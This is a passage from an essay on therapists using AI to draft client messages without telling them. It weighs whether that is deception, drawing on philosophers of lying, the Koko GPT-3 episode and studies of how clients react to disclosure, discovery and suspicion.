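Ruth's true remark about working until nine is what philosophers call a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before.

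Answering a question with another question is the most natural dodge in therapy, because therapists often have good reason to explore a question before answering it. Ana may be asking because the message felt cold, which would be useful for Ruth to know. Ruth deceives her only if she asks in order to avoid answering. She can also ask, listen to Ana's reasons and then tell her how she wrote the message.

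Experts disagree about the last row. The psychologist Paul Ekman takes the broadest view. By the definition in the Paul Ekman Group's *Ways to Lie*, a doctor who deliberately doesn't tell a patient that an illness is terminal is lying, unless the patient had notice that the doctor would do this or agreed to it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article shaped much of the later debate, don't call silence a lie, but they think people can deceive by omission, for example by leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected.

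James Mahon defines deception more narrowly, requiring the deceiver to bring about evidence that leads the other person to a false belief. Someone who only keeps a fact from you leaves you ignorant, not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

Ruth's silence can count as deception even on Mahon's definition, because she also sent Ana a message with her name under it, perhaps with a sentence like "I've been thinking about what your sister said". By sending it, Ruth gave Ana evidence that she had written it herself. It is still unclear whether she intended Ana to draw that conclusion.

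If Ruth approved the sentence about the sister without asking herself whether she had been thinking about the sister, she was also indifferent to whether it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose term Carson discusses, calls this "bullshit". A therapist can do the same while typing every word herself, and telling Ana about the AI wouldn't fix it.

### The Koko experiment

In January 2023, the peer support service Koko became the best-known example of AI-written support sent under a person's name. Koko said on its website that it had more than two million users, most of them adolescents, according to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023).

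Reporters tried Koko for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). On the chat platform Discord, a bot asked them to choose a topic, describe their problem and mark their "most negative thought" about it, then passed the post to another user. While they waited, it invited them to help someone else by picking one of four openings, such as "I've been there", and adding a few sentences of their own. Koko's messages were partly templated before any language model was involved, but Koko promised on its Discord page that the service "connects you with real people who truly get you".

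For a few days in October 2022, Koko let these helpers request a reply from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They could then edit, send or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that about 4,000 people took part and that helpers sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered GPT-3's help on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time, which would make about 15,000 messages. Neither account shows how much the helpers edited the replies.

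Morris announced on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and that response times had fallen by half, to well under a minute. Morris gave a p-value below 0.001, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. But with thousands of messages, even a very small difference can pass that test, and the posts didn't give the size of this one. Morris added that the approach failed once "people" learned that a machine had helped to write the messages.

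Readers took this to mean that Koko had sent distressed people machine-written messages of comfort without telling them. Edwards reported for Ars Technica that Koko had done so "without telling them first", and Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* found no sign that users had been alerted up front. Morris then gave a different account, which New Scientist added to its article.

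| | Morris's first posts | Morris's later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Did recipients know? | The posts implied that they learned only afterwards. | They knew from the start. Koko explained it when they joined, and the messages carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". |
| Who were the "people" who learned? | apparently the recipients | Morris and the Koko team |
| Why did Koko stop? | "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." | The messages "felt kind of sterile", and the team began to recognise the ones that helpers had hardly edited. |

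The two accounts can be reconciled, since the founder never stated outright in the first posts that Koko hid anything. A founder writing a short thread for effect might well have used "people" to mean the team. But the later account comes from the person being criticized, and Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, points out that no outsider could check the claim that everyone knew.

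Grohol also calls the note cryptic, and it was probably even less clear than that. Koko Bot was already the name of the software that collected posts and passed them on, so a user could easily have read "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" as a description of that ordinary service, not as a disclosure that a language model had written the sympathetic message. Morris told Vice that users "correspond with our bot all the time", and offered this as a reason to think they understood, but that familiarity could also have led them to misread the note. He added that recipients could decide whether to read the note at all.

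Morris also described the feature as "opt-in". According to New Scientist, the person writing the reply chose whether to use the chatbot. Recipients seem to have had no such choice, and Grohol could find no clear way for them to refuse.

If the note did appear on every AI-assisted message, Koko didn't lie about them, and a service that labels its messages probably isn't trying to deceive anyone. Koko may still have misled people in Carson's broad sense. A teenager who read the promise of "real people" and then got a warm reply within a minute could have believed that another teenager had written it.

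The ratings are also hard to interpret because it is unclear who knew about the AI. If recipients understood the note, they preferred AI-assisted messages while knowing about the AI, which would be encouraging for services that disclose it. If they overlooked or misread the note, Koko only reproduced the result of the blind experiments.

Much of the criticism concerned research ethics. Koko had run a test on people in distress without asking an institutional review board, which checks research on human subjects in advance. Morris replied that the test would have been "exempt" at a university, since Koko collected no identifying information and didn't plan to publish. According to Gizmodo, a private company that offers support outside formal medicine has few such obligations, and Gizmodo corrected its earlier claim that experiments without informed consent are always illegal. Luke Stark, a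 media scholar, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise red flags. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would have been accountable if the AI had suggested something harmful, and whether Koko had left that responsibility to the volunteers who clicked on the AI's drafts.

Koko had faced an earlier dispute over not telling users about its bot. Grohol recalls that in 2017 the company released the bot on two Reddit forums without warning, and users drove it out. After the 2023 backlash, Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss review of future experiments.

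The complaint about research consent would stand even if every recipient had understood the note, because knowing that a bot helped with a message isn't the same as agreeing to take part in a test. The complaint about deception depends on what recipients believed, and it applies equally to services that aren't running an experiment.

### The argument from belief

Most covert use is less public than Koko's. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* describes therapists who used ChatGPT for emails and messages without telling their clients. Arguably, they deceived those clients.

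1. The client believes that the therapist composed the message.
2. That belief is false.
3. It matters to the client whether it is true.
4. The therapist knows all this and keeps the belief going.
5. So the therapist deceives the client.

**Do clients still believe that therapists write their own messages?** A defender of covert use can argue that a reasonable client no longer assumes a therapist wrote a message unaided, because everyone knows that email programs finish sentences and that millions of people use ChatGPT.

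If that were so, Ruth's signature would be like the butler's "Madam is not at home", a stock example in the literature on lying. Visitors used to understand the phrase to mean that Madam didn't wish to see them, so although it was literally false, it deceived nobody who knew the convention. The excuse works only when both sides know the convention. A foreign visitor unfamiliar with it could have been deceived.

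Clients and therapists don't yet share such a convention about personal messages. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites a finding that people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close ones. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes people who felt "deceived" when they learned that a match on a dating app had used AI to sound intimate. It also describes couples who had never hidden their AI use from each other, so nobody was deceived because each partner knew what to expect. Therapists who hide their use of AI can't create that shared knowledge with clients.

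The objection holds for some messages. Ana probably has no view about who wrote "Your usual time is free next week", so she holds no false belief about it, and Ruth at most leaves her unaware of something that doesn't interest her. But when a message responds to what Ana said about her sister, she almost certainly believes Ruth came up with the reply.

Services have never announced their form letters, but this doesn't show that undisclosed generated messages aren't deceptive. Recipients can usually recognize a form letter because it says "we" and mentions nothing particular to them. When they can't, a template can deceive them too. If Ruth sent all her clients "I was thinking about you on my way home", with their names inserted, each of them would believe something false because of her message, even though no AI was involved.

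**Is the belief false if the therapist stands behind the words?** A draft that the therapist approves can be her own message in the sense that she means it and takes responsibility for it. If Ana believes only that Ruth means what the message says, and Ruth does, then Ana's belief is true.

Ana probably believes more than that. When she reads "I wonder if 'at least I tried' sounded like pity", she concludes that Ruth noticed the remark and worked out why it hurt. If the model worked it out and Ruth agreed, Ana is right that Ruth accepts the idea but wrong about how well Ruth understood her without help. It helps to ask whether the conclusions a client would draw about the therapist from the message are true. Ana's are true if Ruth typed the point about pity in clumsy notes and the model turned them into sentences, or if the model only corrected her spelling. Most of them are false if Ruth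 only glanced at a finished draft.

This makes covert use a matter of degree, which is hard to write into a rule but reflects how therapists work. A therapist who rewrites half of a draft, for example, may leave her client with a roughly accurate idea of where the message came from.

On Carson's definition, a therapist can deceive a client about a message's origin even if the origin doesn't matter to the client. Ruth could deceive Ana about which pen she used. The claim that origin matters serves to explain why anyone should object to the deception.

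Carson defends a moral presumption against harmful deception, on the ground that people can't pursue their aims effectively when they act on false beliefs. Clients act on their beliefs about messages. Ana may decide to stay with Ruth because the replies seem to show how well Ruth understands her, but if that understanding came from a model, she has decided on bad evidence. She may also confide something in writing because she thinks only Ruth will handle it, but if Ruth pasted her words into a commercial chatbot, she was wrong about her privacy. Whether clients care about a message's origin is partly an empirical question, and the reactions of those who found out suggest that many do.

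Misleading a client about a message's origin may be wrong even if it does no measurable harm. A defender could say that Ana wasn't harmed if the draft was good, she felt better, and no confidential information was shared outside the practice. But in his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon objects that Carson pays little attention to other things that may be wrong with a lie, such as manipulating someone or abusing their trust. A harmless lie about one's age to a stranger on a train may be trivial, but therapy depends on trust in a way that a train journey doesn't.

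The argument is most vulnerable in its claim that the therapist knowingly keeps the belief up. Ruth may never have thought about what Ana believes. She uses ChatGPT the way she uses a spelling checker, and she would be surprised if someone asked her about it. Someone with no view about what Ana believes can hardly intend her to hold that belief.

Carson and Mahon disagree over a similar case. A tax adviser knows of an exemption that would save her client a good deal of money and doesn't mention it. Carson holds that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it, so the adviser has deceived her client into thinking that no further saving is possible. In the review, Mahon replies that a duty to tell doesn't show that the person who stayed silent intended to deceive. The adviser may have forgotten or been lazy, which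 would be a different failure of duty.

Mahon seems to be right about intention, but his point excuses fewer therapists than it might appear to. A therapist who has wondered what her clients assume, and has decided not to bring it up because they might mind, knows that she is relying on their mistake. Many therapists have read enough about the subject to be in that position. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, a set of proposals from November 2025, would require clinicians to tell clients whenever AI is used in their treatment. The proposals aren't binding, but if such a rule became general, clients would have the clear expectation that Carson's view requires.

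A therapist's edits can also show what she intends, though they are ambiguous. Ruth may delete "You've shown real courage" because she would never say it, and a careful reviewer should make that kind of edit. Or she may delete it because it sounds like ChatGPT and Ana might notice. Ana receives the same message either way, but Ruth is concealing something only in the second case.

The argument from belief therefore shows that covert use deceives clients when the message is personal, the therapist contributed little to it and she realises what the client will assume. If she never considered what the client would assume, she has misled the client unintentionally and ought to put that right once she notices. The argument doesn't show that automated appointment reminders are deceptive. A service can be responsible for deception even when its therapists are not. If a platform advertises replies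 from "your own therapist" and instructs its staff to send drafts, the managers know what clients believe, because they wrote the advertisement.

### Could the benefit justify it?

Someone who accepts that covert use deceives clients may still defend it by arguing that it helps them. In experiments, people felt less heard when they learned that a machine had written to them, so not telling clients might preserve some of a message's benefit. Doctors have debated the same question for decades about placebos, such as sugar pills, which have no direct effect on the patient's condition. Many patients feel better after taking a placebo, and doctors have long assumed that this effect depends on the patient not knowing what it is.

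The American Medical Association allows doctors to give a placebo only if the patient is informed and agrees. *What it takes to defend deceptive placebo use*, a philosophical paper on the rule, names ethicists on both sides, including Adam Kolber and Bennett Foddy, who think secret use can be ethical. Foddy said that if doctors use placebos at all, they should use them deceptively.

*Ravines and Sugar Pills* (Pugh, 2014) discusses a survey of British family doctors that shows how easily professionals make exceptions for themselves. At some time, 12% had given a pure placebo such as a sugar pill, and 97% had given an "impure" one, a real treatment or examination with no specific value for the patient's condition. About 82% considered deceptive placebo use unacceptable, yet fewer than one in ten of those who used placebos told patients what they were getting. About half said something like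 "this therapy has helped many other patients".

That sentence is true, but Pugh argues that it still deceives. Patients will naturally conclude that the therapy helped because it contains something active, and the doctor's most plausible reason for telling them only this much is to make them think so. A clinic could do the same with messages. "We use modern tools to help our therapists stay in touch" would be true of a clinic that lets a model answer clients' most painful emails, but the clinic would be deceiving clients if it chose the phrase to keep them from asking questions. Koko's note may have been clumsy rather than calculated, but it had a similar effect on anyone who misread it.

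Pugh calls the practice deceptive but defends some of it. The defence starts from two explanations of why deception violates a person's autonomy, her ability to direct her own life. The first is that the deceiver takes control of her decisions, as Iago controls Othello. The second is that false beliefs stop her from getting what she is trying to get, as when someone bites into dog food that she thought was a cream roll.

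Pugh then describes Jim and Becky, who are running from a beast in the jungle and come to a ravine four and a half metres wide. Becky can jump five metres, but only if she believes that the jump is no more than four. If Jim tells her the ravine is four metres wide, she jumps and lives. She needs the false belief to reach the other side, and it doesn't impose Jim's aims on her or frustrate her own. Pugh concludes that a deceptive placebo can respect a patient's autonomy in the same way, when the patient wants relief and can get it only through the false belief.

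Covert AI use rarely meets that condition. Ana wants to ride the bus without panic, and nothing suggests that she can do so only if she wrongly believes Ruth wrote an email. Ruth could write three plain sentences herself, or use an AI draft and say so, whereas Jim had no truthful option that would have got Becky across.

In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI label mainly weakened people's sense of connection to the sender. This suggests that a therapist who hides her use of AI largely preserves the client's feeling that she was there. If she barely read the message, that feeling rests on a false belief about her attention. Some clients come to therapy partly to learn whom they can rely on. For them, the false belief gets in the way of what they came for, which is how deception violates autonomy on the second explanation.

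Even for placebos, the need for secrecy is in doubt. Foddy, who defends clinical placebos, acknowledged in 2011 that there was very little direct evidence on whether deception makes the effect larger. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) has since pooled 60 trials, with 4,648 participants, in which people knew they were receiving a placebo. They did better than people in comparison groups by 0.35 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person from the placebo group would do better than one from a comparison group about 60% of the time. Among people with a diagnosed illness, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations.

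Participants reported improvement (0.39), but objective measures showed little (0.09, which could be chance). Everyone knew which group they were in, and hopeful people may report improvement. Fendel and colleagues also left out groups that received placebos deceptively, so the analysis can't show that an open placebo works as well as a secret one, though it does show that honesty need not destroy the benefit. How the doctor explained the pill may matter too. The effect was 0.38 in the trials where staff told participants that placebo effects are powerful, which was most of them, and 0.11 in the few where they didn't, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. If the same holds for messages, a therapist who explains why she uses drafts and what she does with them may lose less of the benefit than one who only labels them.

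Therapists could ask clients for consent in advance, a middle course between secrecy and labeling every message. The Incidental Economist's *Placebos, deception, and cost-effectiveness* describes a "back door" in the American Medical Association's rule, which lets a patient agree in advance that a placebo will be used at some point, without knowing when. A client could similarly agree that AI will help with some of her therapist's messages. She wouldn't know which ones, but she would no longer assume that her therapist had written them all. Even on Ekman's broad view of lying, nobody has lied to her if she was told beforehand.

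Bok's test for justified lies suits covert use well. As Fullinwider describes it, Bok distrusts the liar's point of view, from which good reasons are always easy to find, and asks whether reasonable people, including those in the position of the deceived, would accept the lie if they knew of it. Ruth's clinic could ask its clients to accept its policy: "We sometimes let a program write your therapist's replies, and we don't tell you because you feel better not knowing." If they agreed, the clinic would have their consent and no reason to hide anything, but if they refused, it would know that it can't justify the policy to the people it is meant to help.

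The test leaves room for exceptions. A counsellor on a crisis line may be using software-written drafts while someone describes having pills on the table. Few reasonable people would want the counsellor to interrupt to explain the software, and many would accept delaying the explanation until the person was safe. If the person asks whether a human is there, the counsellor can truthfully say yes, and the answer deceives nobody as long as the counsellor is reading every word.

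## What clients do when they are told, find out or suspect

To apply Bok's test to its own messages, a clinic would need to know how clients react when they learn that AI helps write the messages. Some clients hear it from their therapist, some find out by accident, and others only suspect it.

### When the therapist is open about it

*For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI*, in Psychiatric News, summarises a study of 201 adults that Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell published in August 2026. Participants rated how acceptable therapy was in five scenarios, from 1 to 7. In one, the therapist used no AI. In the other four, AI helped the therapist communicate, either in live online sessions or in text chats, and the therapist either told the client or hid it. Subtracting each reported drop from the score for therapy without AI gives the scores below.

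| Scenario | Drop from no AI | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 6.57 |
| Text chat, client knows | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| Live online session, client knows | 3.09 | 3.48 |
| Live online session, AI hidden | 4.65 | 1.92 |
| Text chat, AI hidden | 4.80 | 1.77 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned slightly against AI even when the therapist was open about it, and they rejected covert use almost as firmly as the scale allows. Openness still made a large difference. In text chats, ratings were 1.91 points lower when the therapist hid the AI than when the therapist admitted using it. Willingness to continue with the therapy followed a similar pattern. People who knew therapy chatbots were slightly more positive about open use, but otherwise the results hardly varied with background or experience of therapy. Shaw and Bell conclude that transparency "may be necessary but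 insufficient" to keep people's confidence in the therapy.

Researchers call such short descriptions vignettes. They are good for comparing situations that differ in one detail, and they avoid the ethical problem of hiding AI from real clients to measure their reaction. They are much less useful for predicting behaviour. The participants came from the general population, and people in treatment may answer differently. Rating an imagined therapy 2 out of 7 also has no consequences, whereas a client who leaves a real therapist may face a waiting list and has to tell her story again to a stranger.

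Participants who read the covert scenarios knew that the therapist was secretly using AI, but the clients in those scenarios didn't. The score of 1.77 therefore can't show how clients feel about covert messages while they are receiving them. It is closer to a measure of how clients would feel on finding out.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how much people trust someone who admits to using AI for a task. According to a University of Arizona news report (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human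 had reviewed the output. This suggests that a therapist may not reassure her clients by telling them she checks every word. Reis and colleagues similarly found that readers gave a doctor's revisions no credit.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy. People expect human effort in work such as writing, and a person who admits to using AI seems to have skipped it. Trust still fell when participants already knew about the AI and when disclosure was compulsory. The drop was a little smaller among participants with a positive view of technology.

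*The transparency dilemma* concerns AI use in ordinary work, where a client who wants a good logo may not care whether the designer is kind. Therapy clients do care about their therapist's kindness, and a label saying that a program wrote a message can weaken it as evidence of that kindness. Suppose Ana thinks that 8 in 10 warm people, but only 2 in 10 cold ones, would write to say they were sorry about her bad week. Such a message is then four times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one, so it is good evidence that her therapist, Ruth, is warm. If a program can write the message, a cold person can send it with little effort. Ana might then raise her guess for cold people to 6 in 10, which would make the message only about 1.3 times as likely to come from a warm person.

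Those figures are invented, but the experiments in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) measured something very similar, called a message's "diagnosticity". Participants judged how strongly they associated an apology or a message of blame with a warm person and with a cold one. Some saw a label saying that AI had assisted the writer, and they treated the message as weaker evidence of the sender's character. On this account, Ana can lose some evidence of Ruth's character when Ruth tells her, even if she doesn't dislike AI, because she learns that the kind sentence was easy to produce.

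### When patients read an actual message

Trust falls much less in some settings. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient committee at Duke University's health system. Each read invented exchanges between a patient and a "Dr. T" about a prescription that needed to be sent again, nausea from an antibiotic, and a lung scan that had shown a mass. Either a team of doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Below it, some participants read that Dr. T had written the message without text generation software, some read that such software had helped and Dr. T had checked the result, and some saw no note. The researchers attached the notes at random, so many were false.

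Like the experiment by Yin and colleagues, this design separates the effect of the writing from the effect of the note, and the two can be added. The table gives both effects in points on a five-point scale.

| What people rated | AI wrote the reply, not a doctor | Note credits AI, not a doctor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the interaction | +0.30 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| Found the information useful | +0.28 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
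| Felt cared for | +0.43 | −0.19 | +0.24 |

Replies written by AI and labelled as such scored slightly higher than replies written by doctors and labelled as such, including on how cared for people felt. Satisfaction was only 0.09 points lower with the AI label than with no label, and 78% of people who saw the AI label were satisfied.

The AI note at Duke lowered scores by about 3% of the scale's range, and open use of AI in Shaw and Bell's text scenario lowered them by 48% of its range. The difference in method may explain much of this gap. The Duke participants judged a helpful message in front of them, whereas Shaw and Bell's participants judged a practice. The Duke study also compared the AI messages with weak replies from doctors. The doctors' answer about the prescription was "Sure, will send it over now", while GPT-3.5 wrote a full paragraph of apology and advice.

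The setting probably matters too, because a therapy client may want something different from a message than a medical patient does. The patient with the mass in her lung mainly wanted to know what it meant and what to do next. Ana wants Ruth to understand what she has written, so a note crediting software may take away more of what she came for. The seriousness of therapy is probably not the only reason the setting matters. Cavalier and colleagues expected people to mind AI more when the question was serious, and found no evidence that they did. Nobody has run the Duke experiment with messages from therapists, so the effect of the setting remains a guess.

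People who were told that Dr. T had written a message were no more satisfied than people who were told nothing about its author, so Cavalier and colleagues suggest that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, patients who aren't told that AI wrote a message will falsely believe a person did, as the argument from belief holds. But the researchers ran the survey in late 2023, when far fewer people used AI programs, and did not ask participants what they had assumed.

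Afterwards, 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing the use of AI. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, described the message as "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", and Duke decided to adopt it. The only wording that mentioned "artificial intelligence" was the least popular, and 35% ranked it last. The other three described Dr. T. reviewing, editing or checking the message. Preferences were fairly evenly spread, and 18% ranked the most popular wording last.

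The explanation people preferred also gives the doctor the most credit. In the survey, GPT-3.5 wrote the AI replies and doctors made minimal changes, so "written by Dr. T." overstates the doctor's role. Cavalier and colleagues asked which explanation made people most comfortable, and a vague one may well do that best. A clinic that chooses its wording this way could end up with a note as easy to misread as Koko's.

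### When the client finds out

For *Therapists are secretly using ChatGPT* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025), the journalist Laurie Clarke spoke to clients who had discovered by accident that their therapist was using AI. One, a man in Los Angeles, was having an online session over a poor connection and suggested that they both turn off their cameras. The therapist shared his screen by mistake, and the client watched him type what the client was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. The client was too shocked to mention it and began offering ChatGPT's suggestions himself before the therapist could, and the therapist agreed with them. When the client raised it at the next session, the therapist cried and explained that he had felt they were stuck and had gone looking for help.

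Another client wrote to tell her therapist that her dog had died. The reply was sympathetic, but the therapist had left in the program's introductory line, which described the draft as a more human and heartfelt version. The therapist apologised and explained that she had never had a pet and had wanted help finding the right words. The client, who had gone to therapy partly because she found it hard to trust people, felt betrayed.

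Neither therapist seems to have been indifferent. Both turned to ChatGPT because they were unsure of themselves and wanted to do better, and either could have told the client so. "I've never had a dog, so I asked for help in saying this properly" would have been true and rather touching. The same fact looked like a lack of feeling when the client discovered it instead. The leftover line also showed the client that the therapist had not read her own message carefully.

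Clarke had a similar experience. Her own therapist sent her an email that was longer and more polished than usual. It pleased her at first, because she took its length as a sign that the therapist had spent time on it. Then she noticed a new font, American-style dashes from a British therapist, and a reply that went through her email point by point. When she asked, the therapist confirmed that she had used AI and explained that she dictated her longer emails to it. Clarke still couldn't tell how much of the feeling in the email was the therapist's, or whether the therapist had pasted her private message into ChatGPT.

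The therapist's explanation may have been accurate. If she dictated the substance of the email and the program tidied it, most of what Clarke first believed about it was true. But an explanation is harder to believe when it comes after a discovery, because the client now knows that the therapist was willing to let her assume something false. A client who is told in the first session "I dictate, and the program cleans it up" has no particular reason to doubt it.

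In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann explain that trust fell more in experiments when someone else exposed a person's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. They suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy.

Clarke's cases can't show how often discovery ends a therapy. People who weren't bothered by an AI-written email had no reason to post about it online or talk to a journalist, and people who never noticed couldn't. Experiments can't show it either, because they don't follow people for long. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on a review of AI-written health messages, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly, and calls for research on how disclosure changes trust over time. A therapist and client who have worked together for two years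 can talk about a betrayal, and some therapies have improved after such a conversation. But a client might instead stop writing about anything important.

### When the client suspects

Many more clients will wonder whether AI is involved than will ever see it on a shared screen. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from a crisis helpline run by the Vandrevala Foundation in India, dating from the end of May 2024 to March 2025. Trained human counsellors conducted all of them without AI assistance, yet clients raised the suspicion that they were talking to AI in 1,157 conversations (1.5%). The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

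Shah and colleagues used OpenAI language models to find these conversations and label what happened in them. They instructed the models to count clients who explicitly asked about a bot or AI, and to leave out ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" The figures therefore miss clients who wondered without asking, and those who gave up without saying why. Part of the rise may also be because people became more willing to ask as they got used to the idea that a chat partner might be a program.

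Most suspicious clients expressed no clear opinion about AI. Of the rest, 250 wanted a human and two wanted an AI. One client asked the counsellor to end the session, saying "I have chatgpt and meta to get comforting words". The client believed they were talking to a bot, so the complaint was reasonable. They could get machine-written comfort at any time and had contacted the helpline for something else. Another client had been curt because they thought the counsellor was a bot, and apologised after learning the counsellor was human.

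The model also looked for anything the counsellor had done to prompt the suspicion.

| Possible trigger | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No clear trigger | 601 |
| Did not answer the client's questions | 231 |
| Repetitive or formulaic replies | 188 |
| Impersonal replies | 161 |
| Long delays | 110 |

Some conversations had more than one trigger, and the model found none in about half of all conversations. The labels are not very reliable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on the triggers was only 0.37 between two human raters reading the same conversations, and 0.44 between the humans and the model.

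Shah and colleagues note that counsellors may have seemed repetitive or slow because they were handling several chats at once or following standard scripts for safety and intake. A counsellor who asks everyone the same required questions about danger can sound like a machine, so a service that relies on templates can lead clients to suspect AI even when it uses none.

Some clients who asked "are you a bot?" early in a conversation may have been asking about a message that was automated. The helpline opens many conversations with automated messages that give its policies or ask what the person needs. It marks them clearly as automated, but a distressed person can overlook that. More than a third of the suspicious questions came in the first quarter of the conversation, and in most of those cases the model detected nothing in the counsellor's behaviour to explain them.

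### What helps a suspicious client

In 975 conversations, the counsellors reassured the client, usually by saying that they were human. In the other 182, they avoided the question and turned back to the client's problem, for example by saying that they wanted to focus on what the client was going through.

| What the client did next | After reassurance | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 55% | 0% |
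| Moved on | 28% | 48% |
| Kept pressing | 13% | 16% |
| Ended the conversation | 3% | 31% |
| Became hostile | 1% | 4% |

Almost a third of clients ended the conversation when the counsellor avoided their question, which is a serious outcome on a crisis line. Shah and colleagues conclude that acknowledging a client's doubt works markedly better than avoiding it.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because counsellors were not assigned to reassure or avoid. Of the 182 avoided questions, 133 came in conversations where the model had also recorded that the counsellor failed to answer the client's questions, compared with 76 of the 975 that counsellors answered with reassurance. Many of these clients may already have been frustrated, and some would have left whatever the counsellor said. The model may also have recorded the same event twice, as a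 failure to answer questions and as avoidance of this one. Agreement on how clients reacted was moderate, so the percentages in the table are approximate, but the raters and the model agreed closely on whether the counsellor had reassured or avoided.

The reassurance was also true, although Shah and colleagues can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI, which the helpline forbids. They expect such cases to be rare. A counsellor who uses AI drafts can truthfully say "I'm a real person", but not "I assure you; this is not ai!", as one counsellor on the helpline wrote. An honest answer would be something like "I'm a person, and a program suggests wording that I check." No study shows whether a client in a crisis would find that reassuring or would leave.

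A client who asks whether a message came from AI may also be complaining about something else. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. Others pointed to evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or text that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Clarke's client had evidence in the leftover line, but the helpline client who wrote "You are a bot right?" and then "I feel ignored" was complaining about how the conversation was going. If the counsellor only answers that they are human, the client may still feel ignored.

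### How well people can tell

The helpline clients were wrong about their counsellors, and experiments suggest that such mistakes are normal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. People did worst on text, where only two of 24 results were clearly better than guessing. Many of the studies had few participants, so Ramos's test could easily have missed some real ability, but the larger ones also often found accuracy close to 50%.

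Professional knowledge doesn't seem to help people much in recognising AI-written replies. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, gave 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, readers' questions from a newspaper advice column. Each question came with the published expert's answer and one from GPT-4, which the researchers had lightly edited to remove giveaways such as bullet points. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. On average, they rated the answers they took for AI 2.42 out of 5 for emotional empathy, and those they took for an expert's 4.12. Because they often guessed wrong, many of the low marks went to the experts. The clinicians in Lamm's Danish experiment did better than chance, perhaps because the human replies there were visibly uneven.

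Readers' accuracy also varies widely from message to message, which averages don't show. In the couple therapy experiment by Hatch and colleagues, 78% of readers recognised one therapist's reply as human, but only 33% did for another scene, and the rest thought ChatGPT had written the therapist's reply. An unlucky phrase or an unusually tidy paragraph may be enough to make a person's message look machine-written.

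A warning improves people's chances of recognising machine-written messages. Ramos includes a small study of chats in which participants recognised what their partner was 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when they didn't. Only 21 people took part, so the exact figures mean little. Clients who have read about therapists using ChatGPT have in effect been warned.

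Whether a client suspects that a message was machine-written may depend partly on how often they use language models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that annotators who rarely or never used language models were poor at spotting their text and overconfident about it. Five annotators who often used them for writing did very well, even when the researchers had tried to disguise the text. That group was small and selected, and the articles they judged were longer than most messages from a therapist. Still, a client who writes with ChatGPT at work every day may recognise its style in a therapist's email more reliably than the therapist's colleagues would.

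A client in therapy also has evidence that nobody in these experiments had, because she knows how her therapist usually writes. Clarke noticed that an email was longer and more polished than her therapist's others. Participants in the experiments judged whether a single text looked human, and a reader who gets that wrong may still notice that a message doesn't sound like her therapist. This would help a client whose therapist starts using drafts in the middle of treatment, but not one whose therapist has used them from the first message, or someone texting a crisis line for the first time.

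### The dilemma for the therapist

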